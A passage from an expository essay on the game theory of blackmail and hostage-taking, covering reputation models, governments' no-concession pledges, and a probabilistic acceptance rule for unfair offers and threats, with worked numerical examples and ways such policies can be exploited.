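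The commenter who defended the functional theory in 2022 objected that this changes the subject. A theory of choice is supposed to tell an agent how to get what she wants, and if we may change what she wants whenever the advice turns out badly, we can no longer tell good advice from bad. That seems fair as a point about theories of choice, but Schwarz is also answering a question about design or evolution, namely what sort of creature would do well in a world like ours. He would build a causal reasoner who cares about what happens to other people, and he notes that a causal reasoner with a vengeful streak rarely faces blackmail. His suggestion is plausible, since people already have pride and a desire for revenge, and hardly anyone uses a decision theory to decide how to answer a blackmailer.

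### Building a reputation for refusing

Schwarz's victim knows that she will never face blackmail again, but a shipping company, a hospital chain or a government can expect further demands. If it refuses today, the next blackmailer may hear of it and be deterred. That can be a reason to refuse, and it doesn't depend on pride or a new decision theory.

This reasoning is harder to make precise than it looks. Selten showed the difficulty with the example of a chain store that has branches in several towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If one does, the chain can start a price war, which hurts both firms, or share the market. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten off, so it shares the market. By backward induction, it shares the market in every earlier town too, even though starting a few price wars to frighten off later rivals seems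 sensible. Selten himself found this conclusion hard to believe. By the same argument, a blackmail victim pays every time, even if she expects a hundred blackmailers.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, avoid this problem by adding a little uncertainty about what the players want. In the blackmail version, blackmailers think there is a small chance that the victim is stubborn, meaning she refuses however much she loses. Each blackmailer in turn decides whether to demand 40. He gains 38 if she pays and loses 12 on average if she refuses, so he threatens her only if he thinks the chance of refusal is below 76%. An ordinary victim loses 50 on average by refusing and 40 by paying.

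Suppose two blackmailers each think there is a 60% chance that their victim is stubborn. If only the second were left, he would threaten her, because 60% is below the 76% needed to deter him. The first has to consider how an ordinary victim would respond to his threat. If she paid, she would reveal that she wasn't stubborn, and the second blackmailer would be sure to threaten her too. If she refused, she would lose an extra 10 today but might make the second think she was stubborn.

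An ordinary victim can't bluff every time, though. If ordinary victims always refused the first demand, the second blackmailer would learn nothing from a refusal and would threaten her anyway. In equilibrium she refuses the first demand a little under half the time. After a refusal, the second blackmailer puts the chance that she is stubborn at exactly 76%, which leaves him indifferent between threatening her and staying away. He stays away one time in four, which saves her 10 on average and offsets her loss from refusing. The first blackmailer therefore faces a 79% chance of refusal, made up of the 60% chance that she is stubborn and the chance that she is bluffing. That is above 76%, so he leaves her alone.

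The more blackmailers are still waiting, the more the target gains by bluffing that she is stubborn, so a smaller suspicion that she really is stubborn is enough to deter them. The last blackmailer stays away only if he thinks there is more than a 76% chance that she is stubborn. With two left, counting the current one, 58% is enough. With five left it is 25%, with ten about 6%, and with seventeen just under 1%. If a hundred blackmailers are waiting and each starts with a 1% suspicion that she is stubborn, the first 84 don't threaten her. The last 16 might, because she has few later blackmailers left to deter.

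*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reaches a similar result for a firm that faces several possible competitors. A price war against an early one can be rational even if it loses money on its own, because the reputation it creates keeps others out. The paper stresses that this works only because the competitors don't know exactly what the firm wants. If they did, they would learn nothing about its future behaviour from its past behaviour.

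In 1989, the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine gave a more general argument, which doesn't depend on working out exactly how everyone bluffs. Suppose the victim refuses every time. A blackmailer who threatens her must have thought the chance of refusal was at most 76%. When she refuses, later blackmailers raise their estimate that she is stubborn by a factor of at least 1/0.76, or about 1.3. Starting from 1%, 16 such increases are enough to deter further threats. She therefore receives at most 16 threats, however many blackmailers come along, and her total loss is at most 800 on average. If she paid 40 to every blackmailer, she would lose that much after twenty of them. She has to be patient, because the losses from refusing may come well before the savings.

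This argument assumes that blackmailers learn of a victim's earlier refusals, that they start with some suspicion that she is stubborn, and that there are enough of them to make the early losses worth bearing. Private victims, who seldom face blackmail twice, rarely meet these conditions. In *Exodus*, an article on ransoming captives, Weill (2014) contrasts the captive's family with the state, which will face more kidnappers after this one. Terrorists exploit this difference. The family and a sympathetic public press the government to give way, and each concession becomes the starting point for the next demand.

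### When a government's pledge breaks

The United States, Israel and some other governments have said they never give in to hostage-takers. The economists Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit itself to this policy. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, set out the model. The government first decides how much to spend on security, which determines how likely an attack is to fail before the terrorists take any hostages. The terrorists then attack if they expect to gain by it. If they capture hostages, the government either concedes or refuses. When it pledges never to concede, it doesn't yet know how damaging a refusal will be, because it doesn't know who the hostages will be.

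According to Sandler and Arce, the pledge works as its supporters hope only under four conditions:

- The terrorists believe it.
- The government faces no uncertainty about what a refusal would cost it.
- The terrorists gain nothing from an attack unless the government concedes.
- The government spends enough on security to prevent successful captures.

They consider each of the four doubtful in practice. Some groups want publicity or martyrdom and can gain even from an attack that fails or ends without a concession. A pledge to refuse will not deter these groups, even if everybody believes it.

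A government's pledge to refuse every demand is unreliable because the government makes it without knowing who the hostages will be. Suppose that conceding means a loss of 30 today and another 30 through the later kidnappings it encourages. Refusing means a loss of 20 in nine cases out of ten, but a loss of 200 in the tenth, when the hostages are a busload of schoolchildren. The average loss from refusing is 38, which is less than 60, so a government looking ahead has good reason to promise that it will always refuse. It keeps the promise in the first nine cases. In the tenth, it will want to break the promise because conceding would mean a loss of 60 instead of 200.

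Economists call such a promise *time-inconsistent*, because the government sincerely wants to make it but later wants to break it. A situation close to the tenth case arose at Maalot in May 1974, when terrorists seized schoolchildren and Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for them. In 1985 and 1986, the Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three American hostages, despite its policy.

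Conceding in one case out of ten also weakens deterrence in the other nine. Suppose half of all attempts succeed in taking hostages, one successful attempt in ten yields hostages so valuable that the government breaks its pledge, and a concession is worth 100 to the terrorists. Each attempt then brings them 5 on average, so any operation that costs them less than 5 is still worthwhile. If they can choose whom to seize, they will go after schoolchildren or senior officials, and the pledge will deter only the kidnappings that the government could most easily have endured.

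Lapan and Sandler also consider a version with several periods, in which a concession damages the government's reputation. In the example, this damage makes up half of what the government loses by conceding. It raises the loss at which the government gives way from 30 to 60, so the government still concedes when it faces a loss of 200. Laster (2013), in *Calculating Terror*, a master's thesis on hostage-taking, notes that a reputation for never conceding might be optimal in the longer game, but that Lapan and Sandler don't analyse that game in detail.

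Laster's own model contains two types of government and two types of terrorist. A strong government always prefers to stand firm, perhaps because voters would punish it for negotiating. A weak one would rather bargain, but only with a terrorist who wants the ransom. The other type of terrorist kills the hostages even if the government meets his demands, so both governments should stand firm against him, though this won't stop him from attacking. Strong governments correspond to the stubborn victim in Kreps and Wilson's model. As long as terrorists can't tell which type of government they face, a weak one can gain by imitating a strong one.

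A government that doubts it will keep its promise never to concede can try to make the promise harder to break. Sandler and Arce mention a constitutional amendment, or a heavy punishment for officials who concede. Weill agrees that states need to commit themselves in advance, but observes that they have so far tried to do so by naming concessions they will never make. These red lines have largely failed to hold. She argues for fixing the structure and procedure of the decision in advance instead, which she thinks could relieve some of the pressure to concede more each time.

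## The case for accepting with a probability that falls as the demand rises

A victim who pays any demand below a fixed limit attracts demands just under it, and one who always refuses bears the full risk if someone threatens her anyway. A graded policy is meant to avoid both problems. The victim makes herself less likely to pay as the demand rises, so that a blackmailer expects to lose a little by threatening her, whatever he asks for. If he still threatens her, she may pay to avoid the harm.

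The idea started as a way for two people to do business when they disagree about what is fair.

### Unfair bargains that don't pay

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes two players who can each see how the other will decide. They play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

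Suppose one player will cooperate in only three of the four rounds and wants the other to cooperate in all four. He would get 14 and she would get 9, which is 1 more than she would get if both defected throughout. But if he can foresee that she will accept, he has no reason to offer her anything better. Yudkowsky thinks she should refuse, but suggests that she could accept a bargain that leaves both of them below 12, such as 10 for her and 11 for him. He wouldn't gain by exaggerating his claim, since he would have done better by agreeing to 12 each. If the two honestly disagree about what is fair, both still get more than the 8 they would get by defecting throughout.

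A commenter on the post proposed doing the same thing by randomizing. If he thinks 11 for her and 13 for him is fair, she can agree 80% of the time and otherwise defect throughout. He then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as under the even split, and she expects 10.4.

If she agrees exactly 80% of the time, he expects to lose nothing by asking for 13. Another commenter worried about "pirates", players who break ties in whatever way hurts the other side most. Even a tiny penalty deters pirates, so she should agree slightly less than 80% of the time. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later formalized Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

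### Splitting ten dollars

Accepting with some probability is easiest to understand in the *Ultimatum game*, a standard experiment in economics. A proposer offers a responder part of $10. If she accepts, they split the money as he suggested, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who considers only the offer in front of her accepts $1, because $1 is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers her $1. She is much like the blackmail victim who pays 49.

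If the responder refused everything below $5, a proposer who knew this would offer $5. But if he honestly thought $4.99 was her fair share and offered that, they would both get nothing. In *Ultimatum Game*, a reference page he last edited in 2016, Yudkowsky suggests a gentler rule. The responder always accepts $5 or more, and she accepts a lower offer with a probability that makes the proposer's expected share slightly less than the $5 he would get from a fair offer. An offer of $4 would leave him with $6, so she accepts it with a probability just under 5/6. An offer of $1 would leave him with $9, so the probability falls to just under 5/9.

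One way to set the margin is to accept an offer of x dollars with probability [5/(10 − x)]^1.01. Without the exponent, the proposer would expect exactly $5 from every offer up to $5. With it, the amount he expects falls slightly as his offer gets smaller.

A simpler rule is to accept with a probability equal to the share offered, so she accepts $4 four times in ten. The proposer again does best by offering half.

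| Offer | Yudkowsky's rule: chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Simpler rule: chance of acceptance | Proposer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 50% | $2.50 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | 40% | $2.40 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | 30% | $2.10 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | 20% | $1.60 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | 10% | $0.90 |

The simpler rule wastes a lot of money, rejecting even fair offers half the time. Doubling its acceptance probabilities would stop it from rejecting fair offers, but the responder would still accept $1 only 20% of the time, when 55% is already low enough to make that offer a bad idea for the proposer.

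A responder who can choose any rule might try to get more than half of the $10. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay on using the rule in practice, suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. The proposer's best offer is then two thirds of the money, but she accepts it only four times in nine and expects about $2.96, less than she would get from an even split. She could do better by always accepting $9 and accepting lower offers so rarely that the proposer would lose by making them. Yudkowsky answers that a proposer facing such a responder should offer $9 at most 55% of the time, so that she expects no more than $5. That answer depends on both players having some idea of a fair share, which they can't derive from the payoffs alone.

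Yudkowsky also put the rule into *planecrash*, a long fantasy novel he wrote with lintamande. *review planecrash* describes the novel as a series of forum posts with mathematics lectures in the middle of the plot. Children in the novel learn that if another child offers to split twelve sweets and keep seven, they should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. They also learn not to refuse out of revenge. The other child may have made an honest mistake, so they should reduce his expected gain only enough that he does worse by making an unfair offer than a fair one.

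*Probabilistic Negotiation* reports a real attempt. Its author, who ran a risk team at a financial technology company, told their boss before a pay review how likely they were to stay after each possible rating. The chance was 100% after the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after a formal warning about performance. The author received an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. A commenter doubted that this would be well received in a workplace where people weren't used to thinking about risk in numbers, and expected that most employees who tried it would lose their colleagues' trust.

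### From unfair offers to threats

Yudkowsky himself doesn't apply the rule to blackmail. In the 2013 post, he notes that his definition of an acceptable bargain rules out giving in to it. *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, a 2024 essay about voters who considered punishing a candidate they preferred, quoted his view at more length. He said the graded rule is meant to limit losses when people honestly disagree about what is fair, and admitted that nobody has derived it from first principles. He treats threats differently. If someone would hurt an agent only because of how she responds to being hurt, he thinks she should respond in a way that gives them no reason to do it.

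A victim can discourage threats without refusing every one. A commenter on *review planecrash* argues that not responding to a threat just means making sure the other side can't expect to get more than a fair share by making it. On this reading, the victim can give in quite often, as long as the threat still isn't worth making. A supporter of the rule worked this out in 2024 using the game of *Chicken*.

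Two drivers head straight for each other. If one swerves and the other doesn't, the one who swerves loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 100. Suppose both think it would be fair to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each of them an average gain of 2.

Suppose one driver throws away his steering wheel. If the other driver swerves with probability p, her opponent expects 5p − 100(1 − p), or 105p − 100. This is less than the 2 he would expect from the coin toss as long as p is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. So if she swerves 97% of the time, he expects 1.85 and has no reason to throw away the wheel. If he has done it anyway, she loses about 4 on average, compared with 100 if she refused to swerve.

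She can give in so often because a crash would be a disaster for him too. Even a 3% chance of losing 100 cancels out what he gains from bullying her. A blackmailer usually has much less to lose from a refusal, so his victim has to refuse more often.

### How often a blackmail victim can pay

The drivers could compare the threat with a fair split because they had a gain to divide, but blackmail produces no gain. Another commenter on *review planecrash* imagines a silk merchant who meets one highwayman after another, each threatening to burn the silk. If the merchant agreed to an even split every time, he would soon be out of business. It makes more sense to compare the blackmailer's profit with the zero he would have made by leaving the victim alone.

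Suppose she pays a demand of d with probability a(d). The blackmailer's expected profit is then

a(d) × d − [1 − a(d)] × qk − c

and this is negative whenever

a(d) < (c + qk)/(d + qk).

This is the same ratio as in the case for refusal, but here the blackmailer can know the agent's policy exactly, and the agent has chosen the probability herself.

In the running example, with c = 2, k = 20 and q = 0.5, the limit is 12/(d + 10). The table compares a threatened victim who pays as often as this limit allows with one who always refuses.

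| Demand | Limit on the chance of paying | Average loss under the graded policy | Average loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 14 | 50 |
| 10 | 60% | 26 | 50 |
| 20 | 40% | 38 | 50 |
| 30 | 30% | 44 | 50 |
| 40 | 24% | 48 | 50 |
| 49 | 20% | 50 | 50 |

She should stay slightly below these limits, for the same reason as in the Ultimatum game. If she raises each limit to the power 1.01, the blackmailer expects to lose about 0.06 by demanding 10 and 0.14 by demanding 30. She still has no reason to pay 50 or more.

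The policy helps most with small demands. When the blackmailer asks for 5, refusing every time would leave her 36 worse off on average than following the policy. When the demand is 49, how often she pays makes little difference.

The contrast is sharpest in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, where the blackmailer demands $1,000 and both he and the victim lose $1,000,000 if she refuses. She can deter him as long as she pays less than about 99.9% of the time. If she pays 99.8% of the time and he can't foresee which way her random choice will go, he expects to lose about $1,000 by threatening her, so he leaves her alone. If he threatens her by mistake, she loses about $3,000 on average, instead of the $1,000,000 she would lose if she never paid.

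Under the formula, she can safely accept a demand every time only if d is no larger than c, the cost of making the threat. In the running example, that means demands of up to 2.

If c and k are both zero, the limit is zero for every demand. A blackmailer with nothing to lose will threaten anyone who has the slightest chance of paying, so the graded policy becomes categorical refusal. Someone who sends automated threats to thousands of people is close to this case. If each message costs him 0.01 and carrying out the threat costs him nothing, a victim can pay a demand for 10 at most once in a thousand times. If k is negative, as it is for an attacker who collects a reward for doing the damage, he may profit even when the victim refuses, and then no acceptance function will deter him.

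A high execution cost has the opposite effect. If k were 200 instead of 20, with q still 0.5, she could pay a demand for 30 about 78% of the time. But a blackmailer who would lose 200 by carrying out his threat has a strong reason not to. If the higher cost reduced q from 0.5 to 0.05, qk would be 10 again and the limit would return to 30%. Her expected loss from refusing would now be only 5, so she shouldn't pay 30 at all. She can benefit from a high k only when something else makes the threat believable, such as a commitment like the missing steering wheel.

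### What the victim needs to know

To apply the formula, the victim has to estimate the blackmailer's costs, which she probably knows less about than her own losses. If she overestimates them, she pays too often. Suppose his true costs are half what she thinks, so that c = 1 and k = 10. She still pays a demand for 10 about 60% of the time, and he makes an average profit of about 3 per threat.

She can protect herself by using the lowest values for his costs that seem plausible. If she isn't sure that c is more than 1 or that k is more than 10, she should use those figures, which reduce the limit for a demand of 10 from 60% to 40%. If she knows nothing about his costs, she has to allow that they may be zero, and she should refuse.

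A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objects that a graded rule gives the other side no better incentive than a firm refusal to accept less than half, and may tempt an optimist to take a chance. The objection is right, and it's a real weakness when the rule is applied to blackmail. A blackmailer loses 12 on average by threatening a categorical refuser but less than 1 by threatening the graded victim, so he may go ahead if he is slightly overconfident or enjoys a gamble. The victim can increase his expected loss by paying less often. If she halves her chance of paying a demand for 10, from 60% to 30%, he expects to lose 6, but her own average loss from such a threat rises from 26 to 38.

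The graded policy, like categorical refusal, needs a commitment. If he demands 40 and her die roll means she should refuse, she will still want to pay. If he knows she will ignore the die, she is a threshold payer again. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) examines a related commitment in a model where one player proposes policies and the other must sometimes approve or reject them while uninformed. The responder can gain by committing to reject more proposals when uninformed, because the proposer then makes moderate proposals more often. When every policy is viable, the best commitment is to approve one recommended policy when informed and to approve with a fixed probability when uninformed. In some examples the proposer gains too, because her commitment curbs his temptation to pick only what suits him.

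### Drawing a threshold in secret

A victim who would rather not roll a die after a threat arrives can do it beforehand. She draws a threshold at random, keeps it secret, and pays any demand that doesn't exceed it. If the threshold has a 60% chance of being at least 10 and a 30% chance of being at least 30, she pays a demand for 10 with probability 60% and a demand for 30 with probability 30%. For a blackmailer who knows how she draws the threshold but not its value, this is the same policy as rolling a die when the demand arrives.

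In the running example, she could pick a number u at random between 0 and 1 and set her threshold at 12/u − 10 or just under 50, whichever is lower. A draw of 0.6 gives a threshold of 10, and a draw of 0.3 gives 30. Half of all draws give a threshold below 14, and about one in five gives the maximum of just under 50.

Keeping her threshold secret deters the blackmailer only if she draws low thresholds much more often than high ones. Suppose she instead picks any number from 0 to 50 with equal probability. A demand for 20 then succeeds 60% of the time, and the blackmailer's expected profit is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 6.

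The draw also has to stay secret. A blackmailer who learns that her threshold is 30 will demand 30, and one who can predict her die will threaten her only when the roll will make her pay. The die doesn't have to be truly random, as long as he can't predict it. Other people may still want proof that she didn't cheat. The employee in *Probabilistic Negotiation* rolled in private and offered the boss a *hash* of the number that would determine the roll, though the boss didn't think it necessary. A hash is a code computed from the number that doesn't reveal it in advance but lets anyone confirm it later.

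A large group of people can produce the same pattern without anyone choosing at random, if each person has a fixed threshold, the thresholds differ, and the blackmailer can't tell whose is high. If 30% of them would pay a demand for 30, he faces the same odds as with a single victim who pays it 30% of the time. This lets us compare the graded policy with how people behave in experiments.

### How people respond to low offers

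In many experiments with the Ultimatum game, responders often turn down low offers. For an even split to be the proposer's best choice, responders must refuse lower offers often enough that he expects less from any of them than from an even split. Yudkowsky lists acceptance rates for ordinary subjects and for people who score high on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong.

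| Offer | Ordinary subjects who accept | Proposer expects | High scorers who accept | Proposer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

With ordinary subjects, the proposer earns the most by making a fair offer, but only by six cents. With the high scorers, he earns more by offering $4, because they accept it too often.

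CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* gives figures for farmers in Kenya and university students in the United States. Everyone in both groups was willing to accept half the pie. The farmers rejected nearly all offers of 20% and about half of the offers of 30%, but they accepted most offers of 40%. CORE Econ gives their acceptance rate for 40% as 89% in one place and 96% in another, so a proposer who offered them that share could expect to keep between 53% and 58% of the pie, compared with 50% from an even split.

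The students were easier to exploit. They accepted 85% of offers of 30%, so a proposer who offered that much could expect to keep almost 60% of the pie. Even an offer of 10%, which 60% of students accepted, earned the proposer an average of 54%. Proposers seem to have had a good sense of what responders would accept. Half of the farmers offered 40%, while the students most often offered 30%. In rural Missouri, where responders were even more willing than the Kenyan farmers to refuse low offers, almost every proposer offered half.

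So an even split was the best offer in only one of the four sets of acceptance rates, and only slightly better than the alternatives. Most of these responders punished very low offers far more than the graded rule requires and slightly unfair ones too little. Under the rule, they would accept $4 out of $10 at most 83% of the time, but the farmers and the high scorers both accepted it more often than that. A blackmail victim who made the same mistake would deter very large demands but attract modest ones.

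The people in these experiments probably weren't calculating anybody's incentives. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) models responders who each choose a minimum acceptable offer. In this model, a responder rejects a positive offer only if she is spiteful, meaning she dislikes the other player getting more than she does. Moral concerns can raise her minimum but can't produce one on their own. This fits the experiments in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (2012), which found that people who rejected unfair offers were no more likely than others to behave generously in other games.

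For deterrence, it doesn't matter much whether responders refuse out of spite or on principle, since the proposer faces the same odds either way. Spite may even help because it works as a commitment, as pride does. But responders seem to consider what the proposer could have offered. They are far more likely to accept $2 when the experimenter doesn't allow higher offers, and it would make little sense to punish a proposer for not making an offer he wasn't allowed to make. Yudkowsky takes this difference as a sign that people behave roughly as if they knew others were predicting their responses.

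Refusal is also much less effective when the proposer can turn to someone else. CORE Econ reports an experiment in which some proposers made an offer to two responders at once and needed only one to accept. The average accepted offer was 26% of the money being divided, compared with 43% when there was only one responder. A kidnapper who can collect from either of two relatives has a similar advantage, since each knows that her refusal may achieve nothing if the other pays.

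### When other victims pay too readily

Yudkowsky offers a possible reason why people refuse low offers more often than his rule requires. Suppose everyone accepts an offer of $3 out of $10 with 70% probability. A proposer who offers $3 then expects $4.90, which is less than the $5 he would get from an even split, so he has no reason to offer so little. But some people, whom Yudkowsky calls "doves", accept $3 with 90% probability, which gives the proposer an average of $6.30. If he can't tell who is a dove and more than one person in fourteen is, he does better by offering everyone $3. The others then have to refuse more often to deter him.

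The same problem is worse in blackmail, because threshold payers are very profitable to threaten. In the running example, suppose that when the demand is 30, most victims pay 29% of the time, just under the limit of 30%. The blackmailer loses 0.4 on average by threatening one of them, but he makes 28 from a threshold payer. If he can't tell them apart, it is worth threatening everybody when one victim in seventy is a threshold payer. If the other victims always refused, three in ten would have to be threshold payers.

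How often a victim can safely pay therefore depends on how often other people pay. If one person in ten pays every demand below 50, the rest can safely pay a demand for 30 only 22% of the time and a demand for 49 only 11%.

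## Whether a graded policy can be exploited

The formula behind the graded policy assumes that the blackmailer makes one demand, gets one answer, and then carries out the threat or drops it. A blackmailer who knows the formula can instead take the money in instalments, lower his price after a refusal, or mislead the victim about his costs. He may also doubt that she will abide by the roll of a die.

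### Many small demands

In the running example, the victim can safely pay a demand of 2 every time, because it only covers what the blackmailer spent to make the threat. But he spends that money only once. If he has compromising photographs and she treats each letter as a new case, he can demand 2 fifteen times and collect 30 after spending only 2. If he had demanded 30 at once, she would have paid at most 30% of the time and he would have expected no profit.

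She can stop most of this by applying the acceptance function to the running total. A letter that would bring the total to 30 then counts as a demand for 30, even if it asks for only 2. Similarly, Schelling suggests deterring a man who wants to kick a dog by threatening him with a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it.

A small gap remains, because the blackmailer keeps the earlier instalments when she refuses a later one. Suppose he asks for 2, which she pays, and then for another 28. She pays the second demand 30% of the time, because the total is 30, and he expects to make 0.3 × 28 − 0.7 × 10 = 1.4 from it. The first payment has already covered his threat cost, so the 1.4 is all profit. To close the gap, she has to reduce c by whatever he has already received, until c reaches zero. Once c is zero, the limit on a further demand of x is qk/(x + qk), which is 26% for a demand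 of 28 and 83% for another demand of 2.

With this correction, a blackmailer who makes fifteen demands of 2 only breaks even on average. If one tries it anyway, the agent makes all fifteen payments about 8% of the time and loses 57 on average, compared with 50 if she had refused the first letter. So she can make splitting unprofitable, but she may lose more to a blackmailer who keeps coming back than if she had never paid.

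Repeated demands are hard to rule out when the threat concerns a secret. In *Money Or Reputation*, Leppämäki (2025) models a blackmailer who can't commit to not asking for more. He can still extort a definite sum, which includes a "blackmail premium" that compensates him for not taking the money and then revealing the secret anyway. If he would gain by revealing the secret, a victim who limits her total payments is exposed once she reaches her limit, because, as Shavell and Spier found, only the prospect of further payments keeps him quiet. In the running example, revealing the secret would cost him 20, so he would keep quiet even after she stopped paying.

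A blackmailer can also divide his threat. Schwarz and Sonin argue that a manager who can only fire a worker may get less effort out of him than one who can impose small penalties. Similarly, a blackmailer with ten photographs can publish one after a refusal and ask again. If each photograph carries a tenth of the execution cost, a refusal costs him 1 on average instead of 10. Suppose the victim doesn't notice that refusals now cost him less, and pays each demand for 30 with an independent probability of 30%. If he is willing to ask ten times, she pays 97% of the time and he makes a net gain of about 25. If she used the correct cost of 1, she could pay the first demand at most 10% of the time and each later one about 3%.

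### A lower price after a refusal

The same weakness appears in the Ultimatum game if the proposer can follow a rejected offer with a better one. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a responder accepts $1 out of $10 just under 5/9 of the time, so a proposer who makes that offer once expects just under $5. Now suppose he starts at $1 and raises his offer by a dollar after each rejection, and the responder judges each offer separately. Each offer he makes is worth about $5 to him, and he makes 1.67 offers on average before she accepts. He therefore expects about $8.33, leaving her with $1.67.

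Readers raised this problem with the supporter who had applied the rule to Chicken in 2024. One suggested that after rejecting an unfair offer, the responder should refuse any more unfair offers but still accept a fair one. The proposer can still exploit this by opening with 9:1, which she accepts about half the time, and offering 5:5 if she refuses. He gets 9 half the time and 5 the other half, so he averages 7 and she averages 3. Because he can always fall back on the fair split, he never ends up with less than 5, and opening with 9:1 benefits him unless she is certain to refuse it.

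The supporter proposed two repairs. If the responder knows that the proposer tends to improve his offers, she can reject the first one, explain the rule, and tell him that her next answer will be final. Or she can haggle, rejecting his offers and asking for more than a fair share until he won't improve them any more, and apply the rule only to his last offer. The first repair works if he believes that her next answer really is final. The second requires her to recognise his last offer, which proposers have reason to disguise.

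Final answers also lose honest deals. A buyer might walk away, find the alternative worse than expected, and come back with a better offer. Either side might learn more about what the goods are worth. The responder often can't tell these cases from a bargaining tactic, and if she refuses to reopen talks, both sides lose. She could compromise by breaking off talks for good after one rejection in five. She could then accept an opening offer of $1 up to 20% of the time, but she would also lose a fifth of the honest second offers.

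Suppose a blackmailer demands 49 and lowers his price after each refusal, to 30, then 10, then 2. If his target draws a new random threshold for each demand, he makes an average profit of about 19 and never has to carry out the threat. If she draws one secret threshold and keeps it, he still makes about 15, because he can lower his price until she pays.

The safest repair here is for the agent to give one answer per secret and refuse every later demand. She loses fewer honest deals than a trader would, because blackmail creates nothing for the two sides to share. But if she has refused to pay 40 and the blackmailer then asks for 5, she has to refuse again, taking an average loss of 50 to save 5. This refusal will be about as hard for her as for a categorical refuser.

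### Guessing the blackmailer's costs

The victim also has to estimate c, k and q, and the damage depends on which one she gets wrong. In the table, the true values are those of the running example, and she estimates either c as 7 instead of 2 or k as 30 instead of 20. At q = 0.5, either mistake overstates the blackmailer's average costs after a refusal by 5.

| Demand | Correct limit | c too high: she pays | He makes | k too high: she pays | He makes |
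|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 85% | 5.0 | 68% | 1.6 |
| 30 | 30% | 43% | 5.0 | 38% | 3.1 |
| 49 | 20% | 29% | 5.0 | 27% | 3.7 |

If she overestimates c, the blackmailer makes exactly the amount of her error on any demand large enough that she doesn't always pay it. If she overestimates k, he makes less than the amount of her error on small demands and nearly that amount on very large ones. With these figures, putting q at 0.75 instead of 0.5 has the same effect as the mistake about k, and it also makes her consider paying demands of up to 75.

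Setting c to the true average cost doesn't protect her. Suppose half of all blackmailers spend nothing on a threat and the other half spend 4, so she sets c at 2. Those who spend 4 would lose 2 per threat, so they leave her alone. Those who spend nothing make 2 per threat, so every threat she receives comes from someone whose costs she has overestimated.

A blackmailer who knows her rule will want her to think he has spent a lot. He can claim that he worked for six months to get into her network, and the claim doesn't weaken his threat, because he can't recover what he spent whatever he does next. Exaggerating k is riskier for him, because it makes the threat less believable. So she should be especially suspicious of what he tells her about c.

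Underestimating c is much safer than overestimating it. If she puts c at 1 when it is 2, she pays a demand for 10 up to 55% of the time instead of 60%, and her average loss when threatened rises from 26 to 28. This is why the supporter who worked out the Chicken example advises refusal when the victim knows nothing about the other side's payoffs.

Against an anonymous stranger, she must refuse almost every demand if she estimates cautiously. If the lowest values she can't rule out are c = 0.5 and k = 2, she can pay a demand for 10 at most 14% of the time and a demand for 40 less than 4% of the time.

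### Checking the odds

A single payment shows that someone has broken a promise never to pay, but it is consistent with a claim to pay 30% of the time. Suppose a victim who makes that second claim actually pays 40% of the time, which would earn a blackmailer 4 on average from a demand for 30. An observer would need about 140 cases to have an 80% chance of catching her while keeping the chance of accusing an honest victim to at most 5%.

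Blackmailers who have seen only a few of an agent's choices will often misjudge her policy. In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) study a player who commits to a random policy that others can learn only by watching a limited number of her choices. They prove that in most games where one side's gain isn't simply the other's loss, even slight uncertainty spoils the policy that would be best if everyone knew it exactly. They recommend moving the policy slightly inside the limit at which the other player would change their response.

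For example, suppose the victim pays a demand for 30 with probability 29%, just under the limit. Each blackmailer looks at ten past cases and threatens her if more than three ended in payment. About a third of them will see four or more payments by chance and threaten her. If she pays only 15% of the time, one in twenty will make that mistake. Paying less often raises her average loss from a threat from 44 to 47, which seems worthwhile. Longer records help only if she leaves some margin. With a hundred past cases, more than a third of blackmailers would still overestimate a 29% rate enough to threaten her, but almost none would at 15%.

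In principle, a long enough record can substitute for a public commitment. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992) shows that a very patient player can do about as well as if she had publicly committed herself, provided that the outcomes people see are enough to identify her policy. A large insurer might handle enough kidnappings to meet that condition, but a family won't, and secret payments leave gaps in anyone's record.

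### Rolling again

A victim who rolls a die to decide whether to pay a demand for 10 will be tempted to roll again if the result is to refuse. If she allows herself one more roll, her chance of paying rises from 60% to 84%, and the blackmailer makes an average profit of 4.8. An outside observer wouldn't notice, because one extra payment looks like ordinary luck.

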